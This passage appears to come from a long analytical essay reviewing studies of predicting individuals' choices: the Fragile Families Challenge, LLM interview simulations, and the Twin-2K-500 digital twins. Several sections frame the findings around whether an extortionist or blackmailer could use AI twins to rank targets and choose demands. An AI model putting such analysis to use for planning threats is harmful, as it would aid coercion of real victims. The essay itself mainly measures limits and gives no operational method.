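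A boy given the pseudonym Charles attended an online school. The winning model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. That term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out and told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. Bella, a cheerful child from a stable home, lost her father after the period the data covered. She began getting into fights and eventually dropped out of school.

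In other cases the decisive facts existed before age nine but were missing from the data or recorded in too little detail. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activity, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school, and her grandparents gave the family an address near a better school. The survey had not recorded this help, and Lola's grade average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. The survey had no way to record that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

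Lundberg and colleagues organise these failures with a standard piece of statistics. Take all the children who look identical in the data, with the same answer to every question. A model has to give them all the same prediction, and the best one it can give is their average. Its squared error then has two parts:

total error = spread of the children around their average + (prediction − average)².

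They call the spread irreducible error and the rest learning error. Suppose that half of the identical-looking children have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. Even a perfect model would predict their average, 3, and be off by 1 for each child, so the irreducible error is 1², or 1. If a model predicts 2.5 instead, it is off by 0.5 for half the children and by 1.5 for the other half. The mean squared error is then (0.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 1.25, which is the irreducible 1 plus a learning error of 0.5², or 0.25.

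Records of more children would reduce the 0.25 by helping the model find the right average, but they would not reduce the 1, because the model still could not tell the children with 2 from the children with 4. To separate them, it needs a new fact about each child, such as where they do their schoolwork.

Adding variables reduces the error from missing information but often increases the error from having too little data to learn from. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Hardly any combination would occur twice, so the model could not learn by averaging the outcomes of children with the same answers. An expert might narrow the list to 1,000 variables and assume that they matter only individually or in pairs, but that still leaves 500,500 weights to estimate from about two thousand families.

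*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to the word "irreducible", because what is irreducible depends on the information available. This seems right. Nobody could have predicted Charles's bad term from the data the study had when he was nine, but anyone who looked into the basement that autumn could have. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that changing the task can reduce the error, but their word can give the impression that the limit lies in people's lives, when it lies partly in how old and coarse the records are.

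A threatener may be able to predict better than the 160 teams could. The teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead, while a threatener can gather information until the day of the demand. Some of the outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, also depended on decisions by employers and landlords rather than by the families. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts to work better over very short periods, or where a person's past behaviour is a good predictor of the same behaviour later. The Challenge is therefore good evidence that a large file of old facts may predict little, but weaker evidence about what someone could predict from last week's messages.

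A small amount of relevant information can predict behavior better than a large amount of general information. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted who would have or adopt a child better than a far larger set of official records, mostly because the survey included people's answers about whether they intended to. For someone making a threat, the equivalent would be the target's own statement about what they would do, but such statements have the weaknesses that appeared in Milgram's forecasts and the students' broken promises.

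### What a language model already knows

The teams in the Challenge had about two thousand families to learn from. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about family life, which might make up for a lack of cases. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a measure of this advantage, called the equivalent sample size.

The equivalent sample size is the smallest number of people an ordinary statistical program must be trained on to predict an outcome at least as accurately as a language model. To find it, researchers have the language model predict the outcome for many people from a short description of each, and record its average error. They then train the statistical program on data from one person, then on progressively more people, and record its error each time.

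Gao and colleagues used another long-running American survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. They gave GPT-4 descriptions that included a person's age, job, education, health, religion and home state, and asked it about four outcomes. They used survey data released after the model's training had ended, so the answers could not have been in its training data. The table gives a separate sample size for each of two ordinary programs, and each is a lower bound at 95% confidence.

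| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | Wrong for 24% of people | At least 590 or 676 people |
| Drinking alcohol | Wrong for 40% | At least 41 or 59 |
| Hourly wage | Typically off by about $12.50 | At least 17 or 20 |
| Smoking | Wrong for 23% | At least 1 |

GPT-4 evidently contained a lot of information about who owns a home in America. It had no detectable information about who smokes, even though it answered correctly for 77% of people. The likely reason is that most people don't smoke, so a program whose only example is a non-smoker would answer "no" for everybody and be right most of the time.

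The measure compares the model with collecting data, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is. GPT-4 predicted drinking at least as well as a statistical program given 41 people's data, but it was still wrong about two people in five. A newer model might score higher, and the result also depends on how the request is worded and which statistical program the model is compared with.

Equivalent sample size matters most to a forecaster who has few past cases. Herley's attacker had to find many victims before he could learn to pick them out, and he could skip much of that work with a language model that predicted as well as a program trained on several hundred past cases. Researchers could estimate the equivalent sample size for ransomware by training a program on increasing numbers of the Dutch police cases until it predicts more accurately than a language model given none of them. No one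 seems to have published such an estimate for any kind of threat.

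## Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with one person, then had it answer survey questions and play games for money as that person would. They did this for 1,052 American adults, first with OpenAI's GPT-4o and then, in a November 2026 revision, with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5.

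### How the simulations work

An AI conducted the interviews by voice, and the participants knew it was an AI. It followed a script of 99 questions from the American Voices Project, an existing study of American life, so the researchers could not shape the questions to suit their own tests. The script begins with the person's life story, then covers family, work, the police, health, religion, politics and debts. After each reply, GPT-4o either moved on or generated a follow-up question. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the follow-up might be about favourite trails. Interviews averaged about 82 follow-up questions, and the average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

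The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They also took a 44-question personality test and played five economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Each simulation is a simple digital twin. The researchers put the whole transcript into the model's prompt, told it to answer exactly as this person would, and asked up to four questions at a time. For comparison, they also gave the model only five demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party), or the person's answers to the other survey questions. The prompt never included the answer the model had to predict. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, which left 150.

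An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same option as the person.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

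Demographics hardly improved on giving everybody the most common answer, while the interview added about ten percentage points.

The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it with only demographic facts about each person, it reached 62.2%, so much of its accuracy depended on the interviews and surveys.

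### Where the "85%" comes from

The 2024 version became known for a different figure, 85%. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that the simulations replicated people's survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people replicated their own two weeks later.

The researchers calculated the model's score by dividing the share of answers it got right by the share that people repeated at the retest. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model gets 68% right, it scores 0.68/0.80, or 85%, even though it is wrong about almost a third of the answers.

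The same ratio is high even for predictions that use little information about the individual. With the revised figures, the interview simulations score 69.4/79.5, or 87%, but predictions from demographics alone score 60.4/79.5, or 76%. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, and random guessing scores 44%. A fairer scale would put the most common answer at 0 and people's own consistency at 100. On that scale, demographics would score about 5, the interview 50, and the interview and survey together 67.

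As with correlations, a model's accuracy can exceed people's own consistency. Suppose someone answers yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. The groups that the simulations predicted least accurately, such as people who had not finished high school, also changed their own answers most.

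Some of what the simulations predicted may have been temporary. Participants gave the survey answers used in the prompt in the same session as the answers the model had to predict. When Park and colleagues checked the predictions against answers given two weeks later, accuracy with both the interview and the survey in the prompt fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while accuracy with only demographics hardly changed. One possible reason is that a person's mood affects all their answers in a session, which helps the model predict other answers from that day but not those given two weeks later.

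The simulations' probabilities were well calibrated, which matters more to a threatener than the 85%. For 200 participants, the researchers asked the model to give a probability for each possible survey answer, and answers it rated 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time. Demographic simulations were calibrated too, but their probabilities stayed close to the overall share of people giving each answer. The interview let the model make more confident predictions about individuals without becoming overconfident. A threatener could use such a probability in the break-even formula if it were as well calibrated for responses to threats.

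### What a transcript contains

To see why the interviews helped, the researchers had Opus 5.5 look through 200 transcripts for the answer to each survey question. A transcript stated the answer outright for about 10% of the questions and implied it for another 31%. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which all but settles whether she has a supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and used credit unions instead, which suggests how much confidence she would express in banks. (The participants' genders here are invented.)

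In the interviews, participants stated the answer to 32% of questions about facts and behaviour but to only 2% of questions about political attitudes. Their other survey answers predicted attitudes better than the interview did, which is probably why combining the two gave better predictions than either alone.

The simulations based on interviews also predicted personality. The published correlation of 0.83 measures how well they predicted which of a person's five traits are high and which are low. Simulations given only demographics reached 0.73 on this measure, partly because most people describe themselves in broadly similar ways. When people were compared with each other, the interview correlation averaged 0.56. This is higher than the 0.29 to 0.43 that Kosinski and colleagues got for the same traits from Facebook Likes, though the two studies used different personality tests.

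### Choices that cost money

The five games are closer to a decision about a threat, because the participants could win or lose money by their choices.

- In the dictator game, a player divides $5 between themselves and a stranger, who has no say.
- In the trust game, the first player has $3 and can send any part of it to the second. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which counted as two games.
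- In the public goods game, four players have $4 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally, whatever each put in.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other gets $2.

The participants knew that one of the games would determine their bonus but did not know which.

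The extra information about each person did not make the predictions more accurate. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible choices, the simulations missed by 0.27 on average with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with both the interview and the survey. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice missed by 0.28. People's choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21.

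The fine-tuned model was off by only 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This can beat predicting the average because the single guess with the smallest average error is the median, which is well above the average in a game where many people contribute everything.

Park and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people within each game. It averaged 0.04 for demographics and 0.11 for the interview, so the interview helped a little in telling generous players from selfish ones. The 0.11 is about as weak as the 0.12 calculated earlier for a profile based on an estimated personality trait.

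(The 2024 version gave a more impressive score for the games, 66% of people's own consistency. But it used a correlation across the five games for each person, which mostly rewards knowing which games people are generous in.)

People's inconsistency explains only part of this failure. Participants who played the same game twice made the same choice 53% of the time, and the correlation between their two sets of choices was 0.44. By the logic of the retest ceiling, a perfect predictor of the stable part of their choices would have reached a correlation of 0.66, the square root of 0.44, which is far above what the simulations achieved.

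A likelier explanation is that the interviews contained little about such choices. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases, and in 1% for the prisoner's dilemma. The transcripts therefore seem to have contained very little of the person-by-item signal, as described in the ransom example, for these games. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, so they had no commercial reason to look for this result.

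### Hyper-rationality

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* uses "hyper-rationality" to mean the tendency of digital twins to answer more knowledgeably and rationally than the people they imitate. In a game, a hyper-rational twin would choose more like a player who wants only to maximise their own earnings.

To measure this, Park and colleagues worked out which choice would have earned a participant the most, given how the others played. In the public goods game, the best choice was to contribute nothing, since each dollar contributed was doubled but returned only 50 cents to the contributor. In the trust game, it was to send everything, because second players returned an average of 47% of the tripled amount, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was to defect.

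| | People | Interview and survey | Demographics | Model told nothing about the person | Choice that earns most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share sent | 68% | 52% | 54% | 50% | 100% |
| Public goods: share contributed | 74% | 56% | 56% | 50% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 64% | 70% | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Averaged over the five games, simulations given both the interview and the survey were about 4% of the stake closer to the calculating choice than people were. The same was true of simulations given only demographics, so the extra information did not correct the error.

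The term "hyper-rationality" somewhat overstates this pattern. The measure counts only errors towards the calculating choice, and most of the 4% comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, the simulations sent less than people did, although sending more would have earned them more money. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated slightly more often than people, and the demographic simulations almost always cooperated. The researchers point out that the simulations' average choices in the trust and public goods games stay close to those of a model given no information about the person, so the simulations' main fault may be that they fall back on a default.

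Both faults would mislead someone using a simulation to plan a threat. A hyper-rational simulation of the power-to-take game would miss all eight responders who destroyed money. A simulation that relied on a default answer would make the same prediction for nearly everyone, so it could not identify those eight either.

### How much information is enough

A two-hour interview is much longer than necessary for predicting survey answers. When the researchers removed a random 80% of the questions and replies from each transcript, equivalent to cutting 96 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The simulations kept about three quarters of their advantage over predictions from demographics. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy even less, to 68.7%, which suggests that the model relied mainly on what people said and very little on their phrasing.

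Random cuts leave a few minutes on most topics, however. They don't show that a 24-minute interview about one subject would work as well.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) studied the same question using existing records from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for decades and holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They chose it because companies gather similar data through customer databases, loyalty programmes and repeated surveys. Three language models predicted 500 people's answers to 183 questions that the researchers had held back.

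The researchers ranked the remaining questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread over the options. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 if half the people say yes, but only about 0.29 if 95% do. When 95% say yes, learning one person's answer usually reveals little because it was easy to guess. The researchers then gave the models more and more of the ranked answers. Predictions kept improving, but most of the improvement came from the first 75% of the questions, and the rest mainly made the prompts longer.

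When the models had all the information, they predicted more accurately from a plain list of past questions and answers than from a written portrait of the person. Letting the models reason before answering improved the correlation across people but left accuracy unchanged.

The best accuracy, 78.8%, isn't directly comparable to the 72.8% in the American study, because Kinzinger and Hartmann gave partial credit for near misses. Predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%, whereas Park and colleagues would have counted it as wrong. The best correlation across people, 0.59, is easier to interpret. It is far above the 0.11 in the economic games, even though those simulations had a two-hour interview to work from. The German models had hundreds of survey answers and had to predict more of the same sort. More information about a person seems to help most when it resembles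 what is being predicted.

### From survey answers to threats

The answers about money might be the most useful part of such a transcript to someone making a threat. The script includes questions about savings, debts, monthly spending and how the person would find $400 in an emergency. The answers would help show whether the person could afford to pay, but would reveal less about whether they would give in.

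The participants volunteered, earned $60 for the first session and had little reason to hide their circumstances. Someone planning blackmail is unlikely to get two hours of honest answers from a target and would more likely have to rely on stolen messages or company records. Those might leave out the target's finances but could include what the target said about an earlier threat.

A simulation that perfectly predicts what people say they would do can still be badly wrong about what they actually do. In FeldmanHall's experiment with electric shocks, people who faced the real choice kept far more money than people who only imagined it said they would.

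A threatener might also use simulations to choose between two versions of a demand, such as a polite one and a menacing one. In the American study's five psychology experiments, the simulations generally got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated their size. In one, people said how upset they would be to miss a bonus because of a coin flip or because of another person's choice. The difference between the two situations was about seven times as large in the simulations as among the participants. The median exaggeration across the five experiments was nearly fivefold, even when the simulations used both the interview and the survey. Simulations might therefore correctly pick the more effective demand but greatly overstate how much more often it would work.

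The games had small stakes, and nobody in them could punish a refusal, so the correlation of 0.11 may not carry over to serious threats. Researchers could test this more directly by interviewing people, having them play the power-to-take game, and comparing their decisions with those of their simulations. Most of the money would go to paying people to be interviewed and to play, since questioning a simulation built from an interview cost Park and colleagues at most about 72 cents per person for 244 answers.

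## Digital twins of 2,000 Americans, and what they miss

When Park and colleagues first reported their results, outside researchers couldn't get the interviews, so nobody else could test the same simulations on new questions. A group at Columbia University then built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for making digital twins. Researchers have since used it to measure how much of a person's answer a twin fails to predict, and how much of that error is noise.

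### Five hundred questions per person

In early 2025, Toubia, Gui and colleagues recruited Americans online to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and questioned them in four rounds (*Database Report*, 2025). Of the 2,509 people who finished the first round, 2,058 finished all four. They spent almost two and a half hours answering, on average, and earned $37.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
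| Demographics | 14 |
| Personality (19 different tests) | 279 |
| Cognitive ability | 85 |
| Economic preferences | 34 |
| Classic experiments on judgment | 48 |
| Whether they would buy a product at a given price | 40 |

The fourth round repeated the last two groups, 88 questions in all, which shows how consistent each person is.

The questions on economic preferences include the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Six questions ask which offers the person would accept. These questions are the closest the data come to a threat, because refusing costs the person money, as it did in the power-to-take game. Toubia and colleagues used the answers to build the twins, so they did not test whether a twin could predict them. Anyone could now run that test by leaving those answers out of the record used to build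 the twin.

In a first test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each person's answers to the other 412 questions and had it predict their answers to the 88. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guesses and 81.7% for people's own answers when they were asked again. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives 88%, but this ratio is misleading for the same reason as the 85% for the interview simulations.

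One of the twins' largest errors was underestimating how many people would refuse a risky vaccine. The survey described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but carries a 5% chance of death. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins' answers were refusals. A threatener who underestimated the base rate of refusal by that much would badly overestimate the chance of compliance.

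### Nineteen new studies

Many of the 88 questions come from famous experiments, and the model's training text may have included their results. Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 further studies, many with new material (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025; published in *Science Advances*, 2026). They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part. For each person's twin, the researchers now gave the larger GPT-4.1 that person's complete record and asked it the same questions as the person.

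| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person ("empty persona") | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| The full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Random answers score as high as 63% because a random point on a scale is seldom at the opposite end from the true answer. Most of the improvement over random answers comes from the model's general knowledge of people. Giving the model a person's full record raised accuracy by 1.4 points over an empty persona, and by no detectable amount over the 14 demographic facts.

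(The empty persona's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, so even a model that treats everyone alike gave them different answers.)

The full record improved the correlation, so it helped the twins rank people, but it barely brought their answers closer to people's real answers. The clearest case was a question about feeling a lack of control, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

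That result was unusually good. The average correlation across all outcomes was about 0.2, or roughly 60 correct guesses in 100 on an even split. Correlations were even lower in some other tests. Ahn and colleagues cite a median correlation of 0.028 from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), and averages between 0.08 and 0.29 from another experiment, depending on the information provided about each person.

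The correlation was higher than average for outcomes about conflict and personality, and lower for political outcomes and those where one answer would make the person look good. The lower correlation where one answer looks better is a problem for a would-be blackmailer, because blackmail usually involves something the target is ashamed of.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins' answers differ from people's. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too much alike. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. On average, a twin's answer differed from its human counterpart's by 25.2% of the range of possible answers, but from the answer of a model with no information about the person by only 17.5%.

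Part of that difference is unavoidable. People's answers contain noise, so even a perfect twin would not match them exactly, whereas two runs of the same model have the same defaults.

The second distortion is stereotyping, which Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study, explains as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. The better evidence for it is that full twins were no more accurate than twins made from demographics alone. Full twins were also closer still, at 0.132, to the demographic twins, but this is weaker evidence because the full record contains the same demographic facts. The two sets of answers would be fairly similar even if the model used every fact in proportion to its value.

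Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Fourth, the twins' answers were ideologically skewed. Compared with their human counterparts, they more often answered that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more favorable to paying taxes for other people's healthcare and to hiring by algorithm. This could matter in extortion, because victims who trust the attacker to keep a promise are more likely to pay. If a twin's answers are too trusting, it might predict payment from someone who would never believe that the attacker would delete the stolen files.

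The fifth is the hyper-rationality described in the interview study. It includes knowing more than the people the twins are modeled on. In the first test by Toubia and colleagues, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, which only about 10% of the people knew.

### Taking out the average answer

The comparison of twins with random answers and empty personas left out an obvious baseline, which is to predict the average human answer to each question for everyone. This omission is common. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six included this baseline.

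They made this comparison on four datasets. The first two were Twin-2K-500 and the 19 new studies. The third was a 2016 survey of American voters, for which other researchers had published predictions by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The fourth, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. Its makers fine-tuned a model on 170 of them and kept the other 40 for testing.

To measure what the models contributed beyond the average, the researchers subtracted the item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. In the earlier ransom example, the average answer was 60 and the woman answered 80, so her deviation was +20. If a twin had predicted 66, its deviation would be +6. They did this for every person and every question, calculated the correlation between the two lists of deviations, and squared it:

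de-meaned R² = [correlation(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)]².

The score is 0 when the predicted deviations have no linear relation to the real ones, and 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly. It doesn't measure whether the predicted deviations are the right size, so a twin whose deviations were always 30% of the real ones would still score 1.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
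|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Voter survey, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned model | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four. The highest R², 10.8%, came from only four questions and depended mostly on two of them, about political party and ideology. R² was 0.05% for a question on patriotism in the same survey.

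The twins' predictions contained a small but real amount of information about individuals. R² was 4.4% when each prediction was matched to the right person. When the researchers shuffled the predictions among the participants in the 19 studies, R² never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 shuffles.

So how could twins with some information about the person be less accurate than a forecast with none? One reason is that they were often wrong about the average itself, by 8.6 points out of 100 for a typical question in the 19 studies. Another is that their departures from the average were too large for how well they matched the real ones. The best correction is to multiply each departure by

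correlation × (spread of people's answers / spread of twins' answers).

In the 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' deviations from the average and people's was about 0.21, the square root of 4.4%, and the twins' answers to a typical question varied 0.63 times as much as people's. The multiplier is therefore about 0.21/0.63, or one third. If a twin puts someone 15 points above the average, a forecaster should expect that person to be about 5 points above it. Peng and colleagues found that the twins differ from one another less than people do, but the twins still differ more than the information behind them justifies.

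When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first test, which had produced the 88% figure, the twins reached 89% of people's own consistency. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 93%.

### How much of the rest is noise

If people's departures from the average were mostly random, the twins could hardly do better. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 let us check this. For 49 of them, Ahn and colleagues compared each person's two answers, given about four weeks apart, and estimated how much of the variance came from each part. They then calculated how much of each stable part the twins' predictions captured, and how much the person's own earlier answer did.

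| Part of people's departures from the item mean | Share of variance | Captured by the twin | Captured by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

About nine tenths of the stable part of these departures is specific to the question rather than a general tendency. The twins captured only about a tenth of this question-specific part.

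The earlier answer captured 58% instead of 100% because it contains noise. Apart from the person's general tendency, a single answer is about 55 parts signal and 38 parts noise. The signal share is therefore 55/(55 + 38), or 59%, close to the measured 58%.

The twins explained about 5% of the variance in these departures. Another 39% was noise, which no profile made in advance could explain. The remaining 56% was stable variance that the twins missed, so human randomness limits their accuracy but isn't the main reason they fail.

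Suppose the same shares held for a threatener predicting yes-or-no decisions that split evenly. By the rule of 0.50 + r/2, the twin would be right about 61% of the time, the person's own earlier decision about 81%, and a flawless predictor of everything stable about the person about 89%. Even the flawless predictor would, on average, fall just short of the 90% that a high-stakes threat may require, although its predictions could be more certain for some targets than others.

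Those shares may not apply to how people respond to threats. The 49 survey questions had nothing at stake, and "stable" means only that an answer lasted about four weeks. Choices can also be less consistent than opinions. When people in the interview study played the same economic game twice, their choices correlated at only 0.44, compared with 0.61 for the departures measured here.

The ceiling for the 19 new studies is also less certain, because people answered those questions only once. Ahn and colleagues assume that the answers are as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, which would mean the twins captured 9% of the person-by-item signal. If the correlation between repeated answers were only 0.30, the signal would be much smaller and the same twins would have captured about 26% of it. Peng and colleagues thought that behaviour in their studies was "probably intrinsically challenging" to predict.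 Nobody can rule that out without repeated answers, but the Twin-2K-500 figures make it less likely as a general explanation.

### Missing facts or unused ones

The twins might miss the stable part because the records lack the relevant facts, or because the model fails to use facts they contain. A threatener would want to know which, because the remedy for the first problem is more information about the target, and the remedy for the second is a better model.

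The participants' records contained some of the information needed to predict their answers. Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a ridge regression, an ordinary statistical formula that assigns a weight to each fact and keeps the weights small so that it doesn't rely on coincidences. For each question, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the participants and predicted the answers of the rest. The formula's de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the 19 new studies, about twice the twins' 4.4%, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, about three times the twins' 5.3%.

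The formula had an advantage, as the researchers acknowledge. It could learn from other people's answers which facts mattered for each question, while the language model had to work that out without any example answers. This difference explains some of the gap.

Even with those examples, the formula explained only a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues had similar results with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and can find combinations of facts that a simple formula misses. Trained on the full records and answers of 650 people, it stayed below a correlation of 0.29 in the 19 studies, or about 8% of the variance, close to the ridge regression's 9%. Data from more people or a better method might improve the predictions, but these two very different methods reached about the same limit, so many of the relevant facts are probably missing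 from the data.

In Twin-2K-500, ten questions asked whether people supported particular policies. The twins captured about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on these, but less than 1% on the 29 questions outside the policy task, where the signal was nearly as large. The records include each person's party and political ideology, which are relevant to policies but little help in predicting how someone will respond to, for instance, a problem about probabilities. Ahn and colleagues caution that this comparison can't show whether the twins lacked the relevant facts or failed to use them.

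Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested the effect of relevance more directly by having models predict people's answers to personality questions from different selections of their other answers. The answers most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the whole record, and occasionally better. A long profile may therefore have no advantage over a short one that covers the right subject.

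Other researchers are trying to improve predictions from the same records. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts each person's answers into background, approach to choices, and values. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selects the answers that matter for a given prediction. The ridge regression results suggest that such methods could improve on the twins, but that rearranging these records won't bring predictions close to the retest ceiling.

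Someone making a threat would be missing facts such as what the target has at stake in this particular demand and what happened the last time someone threatened them. Of the 500 questions, only the ultimatum game comes close to covering threats.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

Changing the model made little difference. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 had a de-meaned R² of 3.1% at its default "temperature", a setting that adds some randomness to its answers. The newer models were slightly worse at their default settings, with 2.2% for GPT-5 and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 scored 4.4% when the researchers set its temperature to zero, which makes it give its most probable answer each time. Asking it to reason step by step before answering did not beat that score.

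Zhang and Ma tested six models from several developers on Twin-2K-500, including the more recent DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, much the same as in the original test, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. But DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 classic group effects, such as a change in the average answer when the wording changes, while the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. At least one newer model therefore predicts groups better, without a matching improvement for individuals.

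None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The interview study used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but the correlation across people in the economic games was still only 0.11.

Fine-tuning made the twins' answers more varied, but the differences between twins matched the differences between real people less well. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers in Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the 19 new studies. For a typical question, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it captured fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in people's departures from the average. Fine-tuning the smaller model also lowered this figure on Twin-2K-500, from 5.7% to 0.5%.

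The SocSci210 experiments suggest that fine-tuning helps a model with familiar questions but does not carry over to others. One fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the 170 experiments used in its training but only 0.7% on the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which did not have this training, scored 1.8% on the new ones. This may be why fine-tuning raised accuracy in the interview study, where Park and colleagues had trained the model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on thousands of ransomware cases might become good at predicting ransomware payments but no better at predicting who gives in to blackmail.

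Twins built on Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

### When nobody has answered the question yet

In fairness to the digital twins, every method that beat them used information they lacked, namely other people's answers to the same question. The average answer is calculated from those answers, and the ridge regression and XGBoost models learn from them. Twins don't need them, so they can make predictions about questions nobody has ever been asked.

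To measure how useful the twins are, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from more and more people until it did as well as the twins. With the full records, it needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. This is close to the equivalent sample size that Gao and colleagues proposed. A company that wants to know which customers would be most interested in a new product could skip a survey of that size if a rough ranking is enough.

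The twins save much less work for predicting people's average answer. Their average missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people.

This ability to start without data could be useful to someone making threats. An established ransomware gang has its own records of who paid, and could train a conventional program on them. Someone trying a new kind of extortion has no such records, and a twin might offer the best available ranking of the targets. It would be a poor guide to how many of them will yield, which the break-even formula also requires, and the first ten attempts might be a better guide to that. After a couple of hundred attempts, a conventional program could rank the targets just as well, but someone with a single target can't collect that much data.

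## Models trained on people's choices, from chess to psychology experiments

The digital twins were mostly general language models prompted to imitate someone. Researchers can also train a model directly on records of what people chose. Chess is well suited to this because websites store every move, and some people have played tens of thousands of games. If a long enough record makes a person's decisions predictable, the effect should appear in chess.

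### Predicting a chess player's next move

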